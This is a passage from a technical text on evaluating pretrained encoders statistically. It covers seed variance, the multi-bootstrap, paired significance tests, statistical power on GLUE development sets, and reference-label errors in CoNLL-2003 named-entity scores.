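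Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured this variation for RoBERTa-large, with ten seeds per task. They also counted how often two runs give the same answer to the same example. For runs $A$ and $B$ with predictions $\hat{y}^A_i$ and $\hat{y}^B_i$ on $N$ examples, they define consistency as

$$\text{CON} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}^A_i = \hat{y}^B_i\right]$$

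and average it over all 45 pairs of runs. The bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. A second measure, correct-consistency, counts only the matches that are also right.

On RTE, the mean accuracy was 85.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, or about four examples. But two runs disagreed on 8.9% of the examples, about 25 of the 277. Both runs were right on 80.6% and both wrong on 10.5%. Runs with similar accuracy can therefore give different answers on many examples, which matters when a model is used on individual cases such as insurance claims or medical records.

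The disagreements also help explain the spread in scores. When two runs disagree on an example in a two-label task, exactly one of them is right. Suppose each run is equally likely to be the right one, independently for each disagreement. If the runs disagree on a share $d$ of the $N$ examples, the standard deviation of a single run's accuracy is then about $\sqrt{d/(2N)}$. The last column of the table below applies this formula to the results of Bui and colleagues, using the sizes of GLUE's development sets.

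| Task | Examples | Consistency | Measured standard deviation | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 91.1% | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| MRPC | 408 | 92.9% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 96.8% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 95.6% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 95.6% | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On RTE, MRPC and QQP, binomial sampling noise accounts for most or all of the spread in scores between seeds. The ten networks make different mistakes but are about equally good, so a seed that scores highest on RTE's 277 examples would probably lose most of its lead on new ones. QNLI scores vary about twice as much as the binomial formula predicts, which suggests that some runs really are better than others. With only ten seeds, though, each measured standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter.

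Scores varied far more on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The standard deviation was 16.8 points on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 13.3 on the reading task MultiRC. Bui and colleagues suggest dataset size and task difficulty as explanations, but their results for RTE suggest another cause. SuperGLUE includes the same RTE task as GLUE, yet the standard deviation was 16.7 in the SuperGLUE experiments and 1.5 in the GLUE ones, and the mean was 72.9 instead of 85.0. If four of the ten runs had failed and the other six had scored about 86, the mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match the SuperGLUE figures. The larger standard deviation is probably due to training settings that made runs fail, so it is weak evidence of how hard the task is.

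### A new encoder from the same recipe

Repeating the pretraining takes much more compute than repeating the fine-tuning. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds for *The MultiBERTs*, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 chips. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint five times on each of the eight GLUE tasks and also tested them on SQuAD.

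The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 reproductions on most tasks, but above all of them on QQP and below all of them on SQuAD. On SQuAD 2.0, the reproductions scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher (95% confidence interval). Part of this gap comes from longer training rather than chance, since the reproductions trained for 2 million steps and the original for 1 million. Reproductions stopped at 1 million steps matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE, so neither training length reproduced all of the original's scores.

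Sellam and colleagues also compared predictions between pairs of fine-tuned models. On MNLI, two models disagreed on 6.4% of examples if they came from the same checkpoint and on 9.9% if they came from different ones. On RTE the rates were 25.7% and 27.0%. RTE has little training data, so repeating fine-tuning from the same checkpoint already changes so many answers that a new pretraining seed adds little. On MNLI, which is much larger, a new pretraining seed increases disagreements by about half.

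A recent experiment with artificial data found a much larger effect. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned each on a new geometry task. The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on combinations of cities that fine-tuning had not covered ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which networks would do well, as only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the best 15. These were tiny networks tested on unfamiliar inputs, where seeds tend to matter more, so the effect may not be as large for encoders on GLUE.

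Fine-tuning one checkpoint many times cannot reveal this kind of variation. Suppose that scores vary between checkpoints with standard deviation $\sigma_P$ and between fine-tuning runs of the same checkpoint with standard deviation $\sigma_F$. If a team pretrains $p$ checkpoints and fine-tunes each one $k$ times, its average score estimates the recipe's true average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{pk}}$$

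More fine-tuning runs of a single checkpoint shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_P = 0.4$ and $\sigma_F = 0.5$ points, five fine-tuning runs of one checkpoint give a standard error of 0.46, and a hundred runs still give 0.40. Five checkpoints fine-tuned once each give 0.29.

A company choosing between two encoders to download can ignore variation between pretraining runs, because it will use the same checkpoints that the developers tested. Results from many fine-tuning seeds are the right evidence for that choice. But if a researcher claims that one architecture or training method is better, a single checkpoint of each model is only one sample of what that architecture or method produces, however many times the team fine-tunes it.

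### The multi-bootstrap

The MultiBERTs paper also introduced a statistical method, the multi-bootstrap, that takes account of both the seeds and the limited number of test examples. It estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the data at hand:

1. Record every model's prediction on every test example. If a checkpoint has several fine-tuning runs, average their scores in the steps below.
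2. Draw as many pretraining seeds as there are in the study, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw test examples in the same way.
4. Score the drawn models on the drawn examples and take the mean.
5. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the means estimates the uncertainty.

To compare two recipes, the method computes both means in each round and records the difference. Both recipes get the same draw of examples. If each model of the second recipe was derived from a model of the first, the recipes also share the same draw of seeds. Otherwise, the method draws seeds separately for each recipe. The p-value for an improvement is the share of rounds in which the difference is negative.

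Sellam and colleagues used the method with five seeds to check whether 2 million pretraining steps are better than 1 million. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7 to 84.4, with a p-value below 0.001. Accuracy on RTE rose by more, from 64.4 to 65.5, but the p-value was 0.14.

In another example, they compared two ways of training BERT to link occupations less strongly to gender, using a test with 60 occupations. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.13, so the difference that looked clear from the seeds alone could easily have been chance.

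The method's mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of seeds and examples. With five seeds, the method understates the variance between seeds by about a fifth on average, so borderline results call for caution. If one of the compared models has only one checkpoint, the method cannot estimate how much scores from that model's training recipe vary between seeds.

### Five seeds per model

A simpler calculation is enough for comparing two downloaded checkpoints over a few fine-tuning runs. *TabiBERT* (2025) introduced a Turkish encoder based on ModernBERT and compared it with an older one, BERTurk. In single runs, TabiBERT led by 0.18 points on entailment tasks. When both models were then fine-tuned with five seeds, TabiBERT averaged 84.45 (standard deviation 0.13) and BERTurk averaged 84.34 (standard deviation 0.14).

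These standard deviations describe single runs. The mean of five runs varies less, and the standard error of the difference between the two means is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.13^2}{5} + \frac{0.14^2}{5}} \approx 0.085$$

The difference of 0.11 points is about 1.3 standard errors (the paper reports 1.23, presumably from unrounded scores). With so few runs, a difference must reach about 2.3 standard errors, or 0.20 points here, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.31, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either model.

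One unstable model can make a comparison much less precise. On token-labelling tasks, TabiBERT averaged 93.31 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and BERTurk averaged 93.37 with one of 0.58. The standard error of the difference is 0.26, so the models would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the result to be significant.

If both models have the same standard deviation $s$, running each with five seeds can establish a difference of about $1.46s$ or more. With the standard deviations that Bui and colleagues measured, that is 0.1 points on QQP and 2.2 on RTE. Scores averaged over retrieval datasets can vary even less. *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) reports results for five seeds of a search model built on ModernBERT. The standard deviation was 0.04 points on the BEIR average but 0.69 on TREC DL-19, which has only a few dozen queries.

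*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) checked how often a small experiment ranks BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, in the same order as their average scores over 1,000 runs each. With 3,000 training examples, one run per model gave the right order 24% of the time, five runs 30% and twenty runs 56%. Ties counted as failures. Each run also used a different split of the data, so seeds did not cause all of these errors.

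These standard deviations also give a rough estimate of the noise in a GLUE average. If RoBERTa-large's variation on the six GLUE tasks in Bui and colleagues' study is typical, and the other two tasks don't vary at all, an average based on one run per task has a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.40 points, which is larger than ModernBERT's reported lead of 0.3 points over DeBERTaV3. The best of 48 equally good runs varies a little under half as much as a single run, so if both models had sweeps of that size, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.2 points. Even then, the lead would have to be about 0.4 points before random variation in fine-tuning became an unlikely explanation.

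## Whether the evaluation set is large enough to detect the margin

Even if fine-tuning produced the same network every time, its score would be uncertain because a benchmark holds only a sample of the possible examples. A different set of 277 RTE examples of the same kind would include a few more easy or hard ones, which would change the score. This sampling error depends mainly on the number of examples, so readers can estimate it from a published table without running any model.

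### The standard error of one score

Suppose that a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly drawn example correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the result on one example has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent examples divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

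An accuracy of 85% on RTE's 277 development examples has a standard error of 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 81% to 89%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. An accuracy of 89% on MNLI's 9,815 matched development examples has a standard error of 0.3 points.

This interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 examples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute. For ModernBERT's 242 correct answers on RTE, the Wilson interval runs from 82.9% to 90.8% and the normal one from 83.5% to 91.3%, so the choice of interval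 matters little at this size.

The formula also assumes independent examples. SQuAD breaks this assumption by asking several questions about each paragraph, and a hard paragraph can lower the score on all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the mean score $\bar{s}$ within each paragraph $c$ before squaring them:

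$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

### Two models on the same examples

If two models each score about 85% on separate sets of 277 examples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.1^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 3.0$ points. But encoders in a benchmark table are scored on the same examples, and a hard example tends to lower both scores. Much of the sampling error therefore cancels in the difference, and a paired test accounts for this.

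For right-or-wrong answers, the standard choice is McNemar's test. It ignores the examples that both models get right or both get wrong, since these don't affect the margin. Suppose that on RTE, model A alone is right on 14 examples and model B alone on 6, while both are right on 226 and both wrong on 31. A leads by 8 examples, or 2.9 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be a fair coin toss. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, the exact two-sided p-value is

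$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The probability of 6 or fewer heads in 20 tosses is 0.058, and doubling it to allow for a lead in either direction gives 0.12. A lead of 2.9 points is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error of the margin is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which is 1.6 points here, about half the unpaired value. The 95% interval for the margin runs from −0.3 to 6.0 points.

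The exact test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake examined 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and at most 100 pairs of observations. At the 5% level, the exact test gave false alarms 2.0% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the RTE example, the mid-p value is 0.08.

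The same margin can be significant or not, depending on how often the models disagree. ModernBERT-base leads DeBERTaV3-base by ten examples on RTE, and the published scores are compatible with any of these splits:

| Examples only one model gets right | ModernBERT alone | DeBERTaV3 alone | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 34 | 22 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

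The first row is unlikely, because two fine-tuning runs of the same RoBERTa-large checkpoint disagreed on about 25 RTE examples, and two different encoders probably disagree on more. The test also assumes that the examples were not used to choose the models, but ModernBERT's score is the best of a sweep on these same 277 examples. The ten-example lead is therefore weak evidence that ModernBERT is better at RTE.

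Without the individual predictions, readers can only approximate the paired standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of generative models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error roughly equals the standard error of one model's score. In the example above, this rule gives about 2.1 points instead of 1.6, so it may somewhat overestimate the error for encoders.

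### F1 and correlations

McNemar's test doesn't work for F1, Matthews correlation or the similarity correlations, because these are not averages of right and wrong answers. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, recommends the paired bootstrap, which works for any metric. It is the multi-bootstrap without the step that resamples seeds. The simplest 95% interval for the margin spans the middle 95% of the recorded differences. For SQuAD, the bootstrap should draw whole paragraphs, for the reason given above.

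Bestgen compared five systems that classify opinions in laptop reviews. One BERT-based system was almost 5 points more accurate than an older network, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 8 points. The difference was significant, but the true advantage could be large or hardly noticeable. Bestgen also examined a system that rates emotions in tweets, where removing one component lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.802 to 0.791. When Bestgen repeated this comparison on 20 random splits of the data, the difference was significant in only 7.

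A randomisation test gives a p-value for the same metrics. It swaps the two models' predictions on each example with probability one half, then recomputes the difference in F1. The p-value is the share of several thousand such shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

The bootstrap doesn't solve the problems of small evaluation sets. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that its intervals for F1 were too narrow, and recommend Bayesian intervals instead.

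### Power and the minimum detectable effect

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it finds a true margin of a given size significant, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The smallest true margin that reaches this power is the minimum detectable effect (MDE). If $d$ is the share of examples that only one model gets right, the MDE is approximately

$$\delta \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

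A measured margin must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true margin is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, 80% of samples will pass it. When two models disagree on 12% of RTE's 277 examples, the smallest margin detectable at that rate is 5.8 points. When they disagree on 7% of examples, detecting a margin of 0.3 points takes about 60,000 examples, six times as many as MNLI's matched development set contains.

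*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends estimating power by simulation, which also works where no formula exists. In one of its examples, a test set has 500 items, the new model's true accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, and the two models agree on 90% of items. Only the new model is right on 6% of items, and only the old one on 4%. The simulation draws 500 items with these probabilities, runs McNemar's test and repeats this many times. Power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction, which is only about 25% here. With 2,000 items it would be nearly 80%.

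For F1, the simulation needs more assumptions, including how common each label is and how often the models err on it. Trying several plausible values shows how much the answer depends on them.

### What GLUE could detect in 2020

Card and colleagues then estimated the MDE for GLUE's accuracy tasks. They needed to know how often strong models agree, so they collected the test-set predictions of ten systems, including BERT, RoBERTa and four versions of ELECTRA. From these they fitted a regression:

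$$\text{agreement} = 0.41 + 0.58 \cdot \text{accuracy of the weaker model} - 0.47 \cdot \text{margin}$$

The regression explains 97% of the variance in agreement between models. Better models agree more because they make fewer errors. Card and colleagues fitted a separate regression for SQuAD 2.0.

They also gathered 119 comparisons from 14 papers, 57 of which claimed an improvement over the best earlier result. The table compares the minimum detectable effect (MDE) with the average claimed gain and with the next gain that a regression on these results predicts. All figures are for test sets and date from May 2020.

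| Task | Test examples | Best accuracy | MDE (points) | Average claimed gain | Predicted next gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7 | 1.23 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5 | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| MNLI matched | 9,796 | 91.6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| MNLI mismatched | 9,847 | 91.3 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
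| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 90.7 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 0.53 |

On MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed gain was well below the minimum detectable effect (MDE), and Card and colleagues suggested enlarging these test sets or retiring them. Average gains on the other tasks compare better with the MDE, but they include large early gains such as BERT's. The predicted next gain exceeds the MDE only on QNLI. The SQuAD figure is also probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats questions about the same paragraph as independent.

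Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated the power of each claimed improvement from the results of the others. They estimated that 46% of the claims had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. Both figures come from regressions because most of the original models' predictions were unavailable.

Scores have risen since 2020. Models with fewer errors disagree less, which lowers the minimum detectable effect (MDE), but they also leave less room for improvement. If the best accuracy on MRPC rises from 92% to 94%, the regression for agreement predicts that the MDE falls from 1.6 to about 1.4 points. The regression for gains predicts that the improvement, which was already close to zero, falls by about half a point. Because the expected improvement falls by more than the MDE, higher scores make the next improvement harder to detect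 on a set of fixed size.

### What the development sets can detect

Recent encoder papers mostly report development-set scores, and several of these sets are much smaller than the test sets. Applying the same agreement regression to typical scores of recent base-size encoders gives these rough values:

| Task | Development examples | Assumed accuracy | Standard error of one score | MDE (points) |
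|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 85% | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| MRPC | 408 | 90% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 95% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 93% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| MNLI matched | 9,815 | 89% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 92% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

ModernBERT's largest leads over DeBERTaV3 at base size are 3.6 points on RTE and 2.7 on MRPC, both below the minimum detectable effect. DeBERTaV3 leads on MNLI by only about one point, but that is more than three standard errors. The best-supported difference between the two models therefore favours DeBERTaV3, even though its average score is lower.

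Fine-tuning with several seeds can make a small set more informative. Wang distinguishes noise in a model's predictions from noise in the choice of examples. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first. On RTE, two encoders of similar quality should disagree on about 12% of examples, while two runs of the same encoder disagreed on 8.9%. If both encoders are that unstable, most of the noise in a single comparison comes from fine-tuning. Averaging five runs of each would lower $d$ in the MDE formula from 0.12 to about $0.031 + 0.089/5 = 0.049$, and the MDE from 5.8 to 3.7 points. Even with unlimited seeds, the MDE would stay near 3 points.

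### Why significant gains are often exaggerated

A significant result from a small set usually overstates the true margin. In the 500-item example, the models disagree on about 50 items. The exact test then requires a split of at least 33 to 17, which is a lead of 3.2 points. The true margin is 2 points, so the lead can reach significance only when chance has made it look larger. Card and colleagues estimate that significant leads in this setting average almost 4 points, or 1.9 times the true margin. With 2,000 items, the factor falls to 1.1. Low power also makes a significant result more likely to favour the wrong model.

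On RTE's development set, two models that disagree on 34 examples need a lead of at least 14 examples, or 5.1 points, for a significant result. If the true margin is one point, every significant lead for the better model is at least five times the true margin. So significance testing alone can't make a collection of published gains reliable if researchers mainly highlight the significant ones. A replication on new examples will tend to find a smaller gain, even if the original team made no mistake.

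### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

In the McNemar example, the interval from −0.3 to 6.0 points includes zero, but it also includes margins that would matter to most users. The 277 examples were too few to tell whether the two models differ, so a paper shouldn't cite this result as evidence that they are equally good.

Showing that two models are practically equal requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as one point, and conclude that the models are equivalent only if a confidence interval for the difference, usually at 90%, lies entirely within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this kind, with bounds fixed in advance. RTE's development set is too small to show equivalence between similar encoders. Even if two models had identical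 scores but disagreed on 34 examples, the 90% interval would extend 3.5 points either way. On MNLI it would extend about 0.4 points, so a test could establish equivalence within one point.

Two systems almost never perform exactly alike, so on a large enough evaluation set any difference between them becomes significant (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020, *NLPStatTest*). On QQP's test set, a true margin of 0.11 points would usually be significant, although it amounts to about one question in 900. Zhu, Mak and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the effect as well as the p-value.

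Bestgen argues that an interval for the margin makes it easier to judge whether the difference matters, because readers can compare both ends with the smallest gain they care about. That minimum depends on the use and on cost. DeBERTaV3's lead on MNLI is probably real, but someone who processes billions of documents may still prefer a faster encoder that makes one more error per hundred answers.

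### Error bars in practice

In 2024, Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer evaluations of language models, and in 2025 Bowyer and colleagues wrote that benchmarks rarely quantify uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors typical evaluation pipelines do report are 40 to 60% too small.

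Some recent encoder papers do run significance tests. *TabiBERT* compared two models over five seeds. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) pretrained BERT-base models with different tokenizers, compared them with McNemar's test, and marked those that did not differ significantly from the best. They applied a Bonferroni correction for 26 tests, so each p-value had to be below about 0.002. But they pretrained only one model per tokenizer, so the tests don't cover variation between pretraining seeds.

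Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with each score, and the paired difference and its confidence interval for each comparison. He suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point margin takes 969. Software can now do most of these calculations. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered standard errors and power, and corrects for the number of comparisons across all pairs of models, including any an author might leave out.

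Paired tests require each model's prediction on every example, and an author who copies a baseline score from an earlier paper doesn't have those predictions. Card and colleagues therefore ask developers to release their fine-tuned checkpoints, or leaderboard owners to publish models' predictions on development data, which for RTE would be a file of 277 labels.

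## What named-entity and part-of-speech scores can still distinguish

Named-entity and part-of-speech test sets contain thousands of labelled names and words, so their scores have less sampling error than scores on RTE. But on the best-known sets, good models have scored within a point or two of one another for years, and many of their errors come from mistakes or inconsistencies in the reference labels. Papers also differ in what they count and in how much text they give a model.

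### From word pieces to names

An encoder labels tokens, which can be pieces of words, while the reference labels apply to whole words. When a word is split into several tokens, scoring programs usually keep only the first token's label, as Devlin and colleagues did. Most entity datasets use the BIO scheme, in which B marks the first word of a name, I marks a later word in it, and O marks a word outside any name. "United Nations" gets B-ORG and I-ORG. Scoring programs then join the B and I labels into names and compare these with the reference.

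Scoring every piece separately would make the result depend on the tokenizer. If two models mislabel the same word in a ten-word sentence, both get 90% when scored by words. Model A's tokenizer keeps every word whole, so A also gets 90% when scored by pieces. If model B's tokenizer cuts one of the correctly labelled words into five pieces, B gets 13 of 14 pieces right, or 93%. If it cuts the mislabelled word into five pieces instead, B gets 9 of 14, or 64%.

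*TabiBERT* therefore argues that models with different tokenizers must be compared at word level. It reasons that splitting words more finely inflates piece-level scores, although the example above shows that the bias can go either way. The paper doesn't report piece-level scores, so the size of the effect in Turkish is unknown. The tokenizers differ enough for it to matter, since the multilingual encoder mmBERT needs 41% more tokens than TabiBERT for the same Turkish text.

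The word-level results are close. mmBERT has a micro-F1 score of 93.81, BERTurk 93.67, YTU-Cosmos-BERT 93.60 and TabiBERT 93.42. Micro-F1 pools the names or words of all types before computing precision and recall. BERTurk's lead of 0.25 points over TabiBERT comes almost entirely from WikiNER, one of four datasets in the average, where BERTurk scores 79.4 and TabiBERT 76.4 on 1,000 test sentences. The two models are 0.03 points apart on WikiANN, which has ten times as many sentences and makes up three quarters of the average.

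Tokenizers such as RoBERTa's encode "Baghdad" differently depending on whether a space comes before it. Entity datasets store sentences as lists of words without spaces, so a script that tokenizes each word as stored gives the encoder tokens that rarely appeared in the middle of a sentence during pretraining. Park and colleagues put a space before every word to prevent this. Leaving out this step could put RoBERTa at a disadvantage against BERT, whose tokenizer doesn't encode spaces.

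### Why CoNLL-2003 scores from different papers don't match

Some names are impossible to classify from one sentence. For example, the CoNLL-2003 test set contains the line "Seagramd ace 20/11/96 5,000 Japan". Annotators who rechecked the labels used the neighbouring lines to work out that it belongs to a shipping table and that "Seagramd ace" is a vessel. A model given one sentence at a time doesn't have those lines.

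Papers differ in how much context they give the model. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT the surrounding document. ACE, which combines the vectors of several pretrained models, has a published score of 94.60. Rücker and Akbik (2023) reran ACE for *CleanCoNLL*, but they used the sentence-level version because the document-level one needed too much compute, and they got 93.56. Context probably explains much of that one-point gap, which is larger than many claimed improvements.

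The training data can differ too. In *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) followed several earlier papers and trained on both the training and development sets, which adds 23% more sentences. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) trained only on the training set and used the development set to choose settings.

Scoring scripts treat malformed output differently. If a model labels "the United Nations" as O, I-ORG, I-ORG, with no B label to start the name, a lenient script counts it as an organisation, while a strict one discards it. The original CoNLL-2003 files complicate this because they label the first word of a name I unless it directly follows another name of the same type.

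Rankings can also depend on which entity types are counted. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (Znotins, 2026) reports results with and without the miscellaneous class. A Latvian DeBERTa leads a Latvian RoBERTa by 89.0 to 88.7 when that class is excluded, but trails it by 83.0 to 83.6 when it is included. If a paper reported only one of these results, the model that appeared better would depend on which one it reported. Neither ranking is well supported, however, because both margins are about one standard error or less over five seeds.

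### A margin of eleven names

The CoNLL-2003 test set has 5,648 names. The usual count of 3,684 sentences appears to include a marker line for each of the 231 documents, which leaves 3,453 real sentences. Strong models have F1 scores from about 92.8 (BERT-large) to 94.6. When Liu and Ritter relabelled the test articles by hand, their labels matched the originals with an F1 of 95.46, less than a point above the best system.

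If a model predicts about as many names as the reference contains, 0.2 points of F1 amount to 11 names. Card and colleagues' regression suggests that two models near 94% disagree on about 4.5% of answers. Treating F1 like accuracy, the standard error of the margin is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.045}{5648}} \approx 0.28 \text{ points}$$

A lead has to reach about 0.55 points, or 31 names, to be significant at the 5% level. Even this threshold is too low, because the formula treats names as independent when the same ones recur within a document. Scores also vary with the random seed. In Rücker and Akbik's runs of FLERT, a tagger built on XLM-RoBERTa-large that reads the surrounding document, the standard deviation was 0.27 points, so two runs of the same model would typically differ by more than 0.2 points.

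### Correcting the reference labels

For *CrossWeigh*, five annotators rechecked the whole test set, with two checking each sentence, and corrected 186 sentences, or 5.4%. The scores of six older models rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points, and their order hardly changed. Two models that had scored 90.64 and 90.65 moved apart to 91.47 and 91.87, which Wang, Shang and colleagues took as a sign that the corrected set may distinguish models better. The evidence for this is thin, because the new gap of 0.40 is about 1.7 standard errors, given five runs per model and the reported standard deviations.

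Rücker and Akbik made more changes. Starting from an earlier correction, they linked names to Wikipedia pages and used the pages' categories to check the entity types. They then trained models on most of the corpus, compared the predictions with the labels on the rest, and reviewed the disagreements by hand. In total they changed 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. They also trained and tested four models on several versions of the data:

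| Model | Original labels | *CrossWeigh* test labels | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.77 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| ACE (sentence-level) | 93.56 | 94.77 | 95.89 |
| Biaffine | 93.84 | 95.00 | 97.08 |
| FLERT | 93.94 | 95.28 | 96.98 |

Flair is an older tagger built on a character-level language model. Biaffine uses the same encoder as FLERT but classifies whole spans instead of single words. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 1.2 points on the original labels to 2.9 on CleanCoNLL. FLERT and Biaffine switched ranks, but they are only 0.1 points apart on both sets of labels, a difference of about six names.

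Two annotators also examined 100 of FLERT's errors on each version. On the original labels, 47 of the 100 were correct predictions counted as errors because the label was wrong, compared with 6 on CleanCoNLL. FLERT's error on the original set was about 6 points, and removing 47% of it would give a score of 96.8, close to the 96.98 measured on CleanCoNLL.

The wider gaps may not come only from better labels. The CleanCoNLL models also trained on corrected data, so part of the improvement may come from learning more consistent rules. The first round of checking used the same kind of tagger as FLERT to flag suspicious labels. This tagger didn't flag mistakes in the reference that it also made, so the remaining mistakes may favour FLERT and similar models. The annotators also saw the model's suggestions while choosing labels, and the same people later judged the errors.

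The two corrections contradict each other. In the headline "JAPAN GET LUCKY WIN, CHINA IN SURPRISE DEFEAT", the *CrossWeigh* annotators marked both countries as locations because they read the guidelines as requiring this even for sports teams. Rücker and Akbik linked both names to national football teams, which they label as organisations. Either rule is workable, but a model that has learned one loses points when scored under the other.

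Random label errors are less likely to change a ranking than consistent ones, because they affect all models about equally. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a true margin of 1.00 points shrinks to about 0.95. Consistent errors also occur in the training data, so a model can learn to repeat them and be marked correct. On the original CoNLL-2003 labels, some of a high score may therefore come from repeating the annotators' errors.

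### The same task on news from 2020

Liu and Ritter tested whether years of work on the CoNLL-2003 test set had produced models that do well only on that set. They collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, matching the original test set's source, time of year and length, and labelled the 4,007 names in them. They then trained more than 20 models on the original training data and tested each with five seeds.

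The older networks did much worse on the new articles. One with fixed word vectors lost 20% of its F1 score, and Flair lost 5.6%. BERT-large lost 2.0%, while RoBERTa-large gained 0.6%. If both had scored 92 on the old test set, they would be about 2.4 points apart on the new one. Flair fell seven places in the ranking, and the base-size XLM-RoBERTa rose five.

Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to 2.7 points on the new one, whereas overfitting to the old set should have made gains shrink. The steep losses of the older networks account for much of this slope, so it shouldn't be used to predict how a 0.2-point margin between two current encoders would change on the new set. Liu and Ritter also divided the old data into new training and test sets, and most models scored as well as before or better. They concluded that the drop on recent articles came mainly from outdated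 pretraining text.

This means CoNLL-2003 understated some real differences between encoders. But the new set relies mostly on one annotator's labels, and because it has fewer names than the original, it can't show whether small score differences are real either.

### The ceiling in part-of-speech tagging

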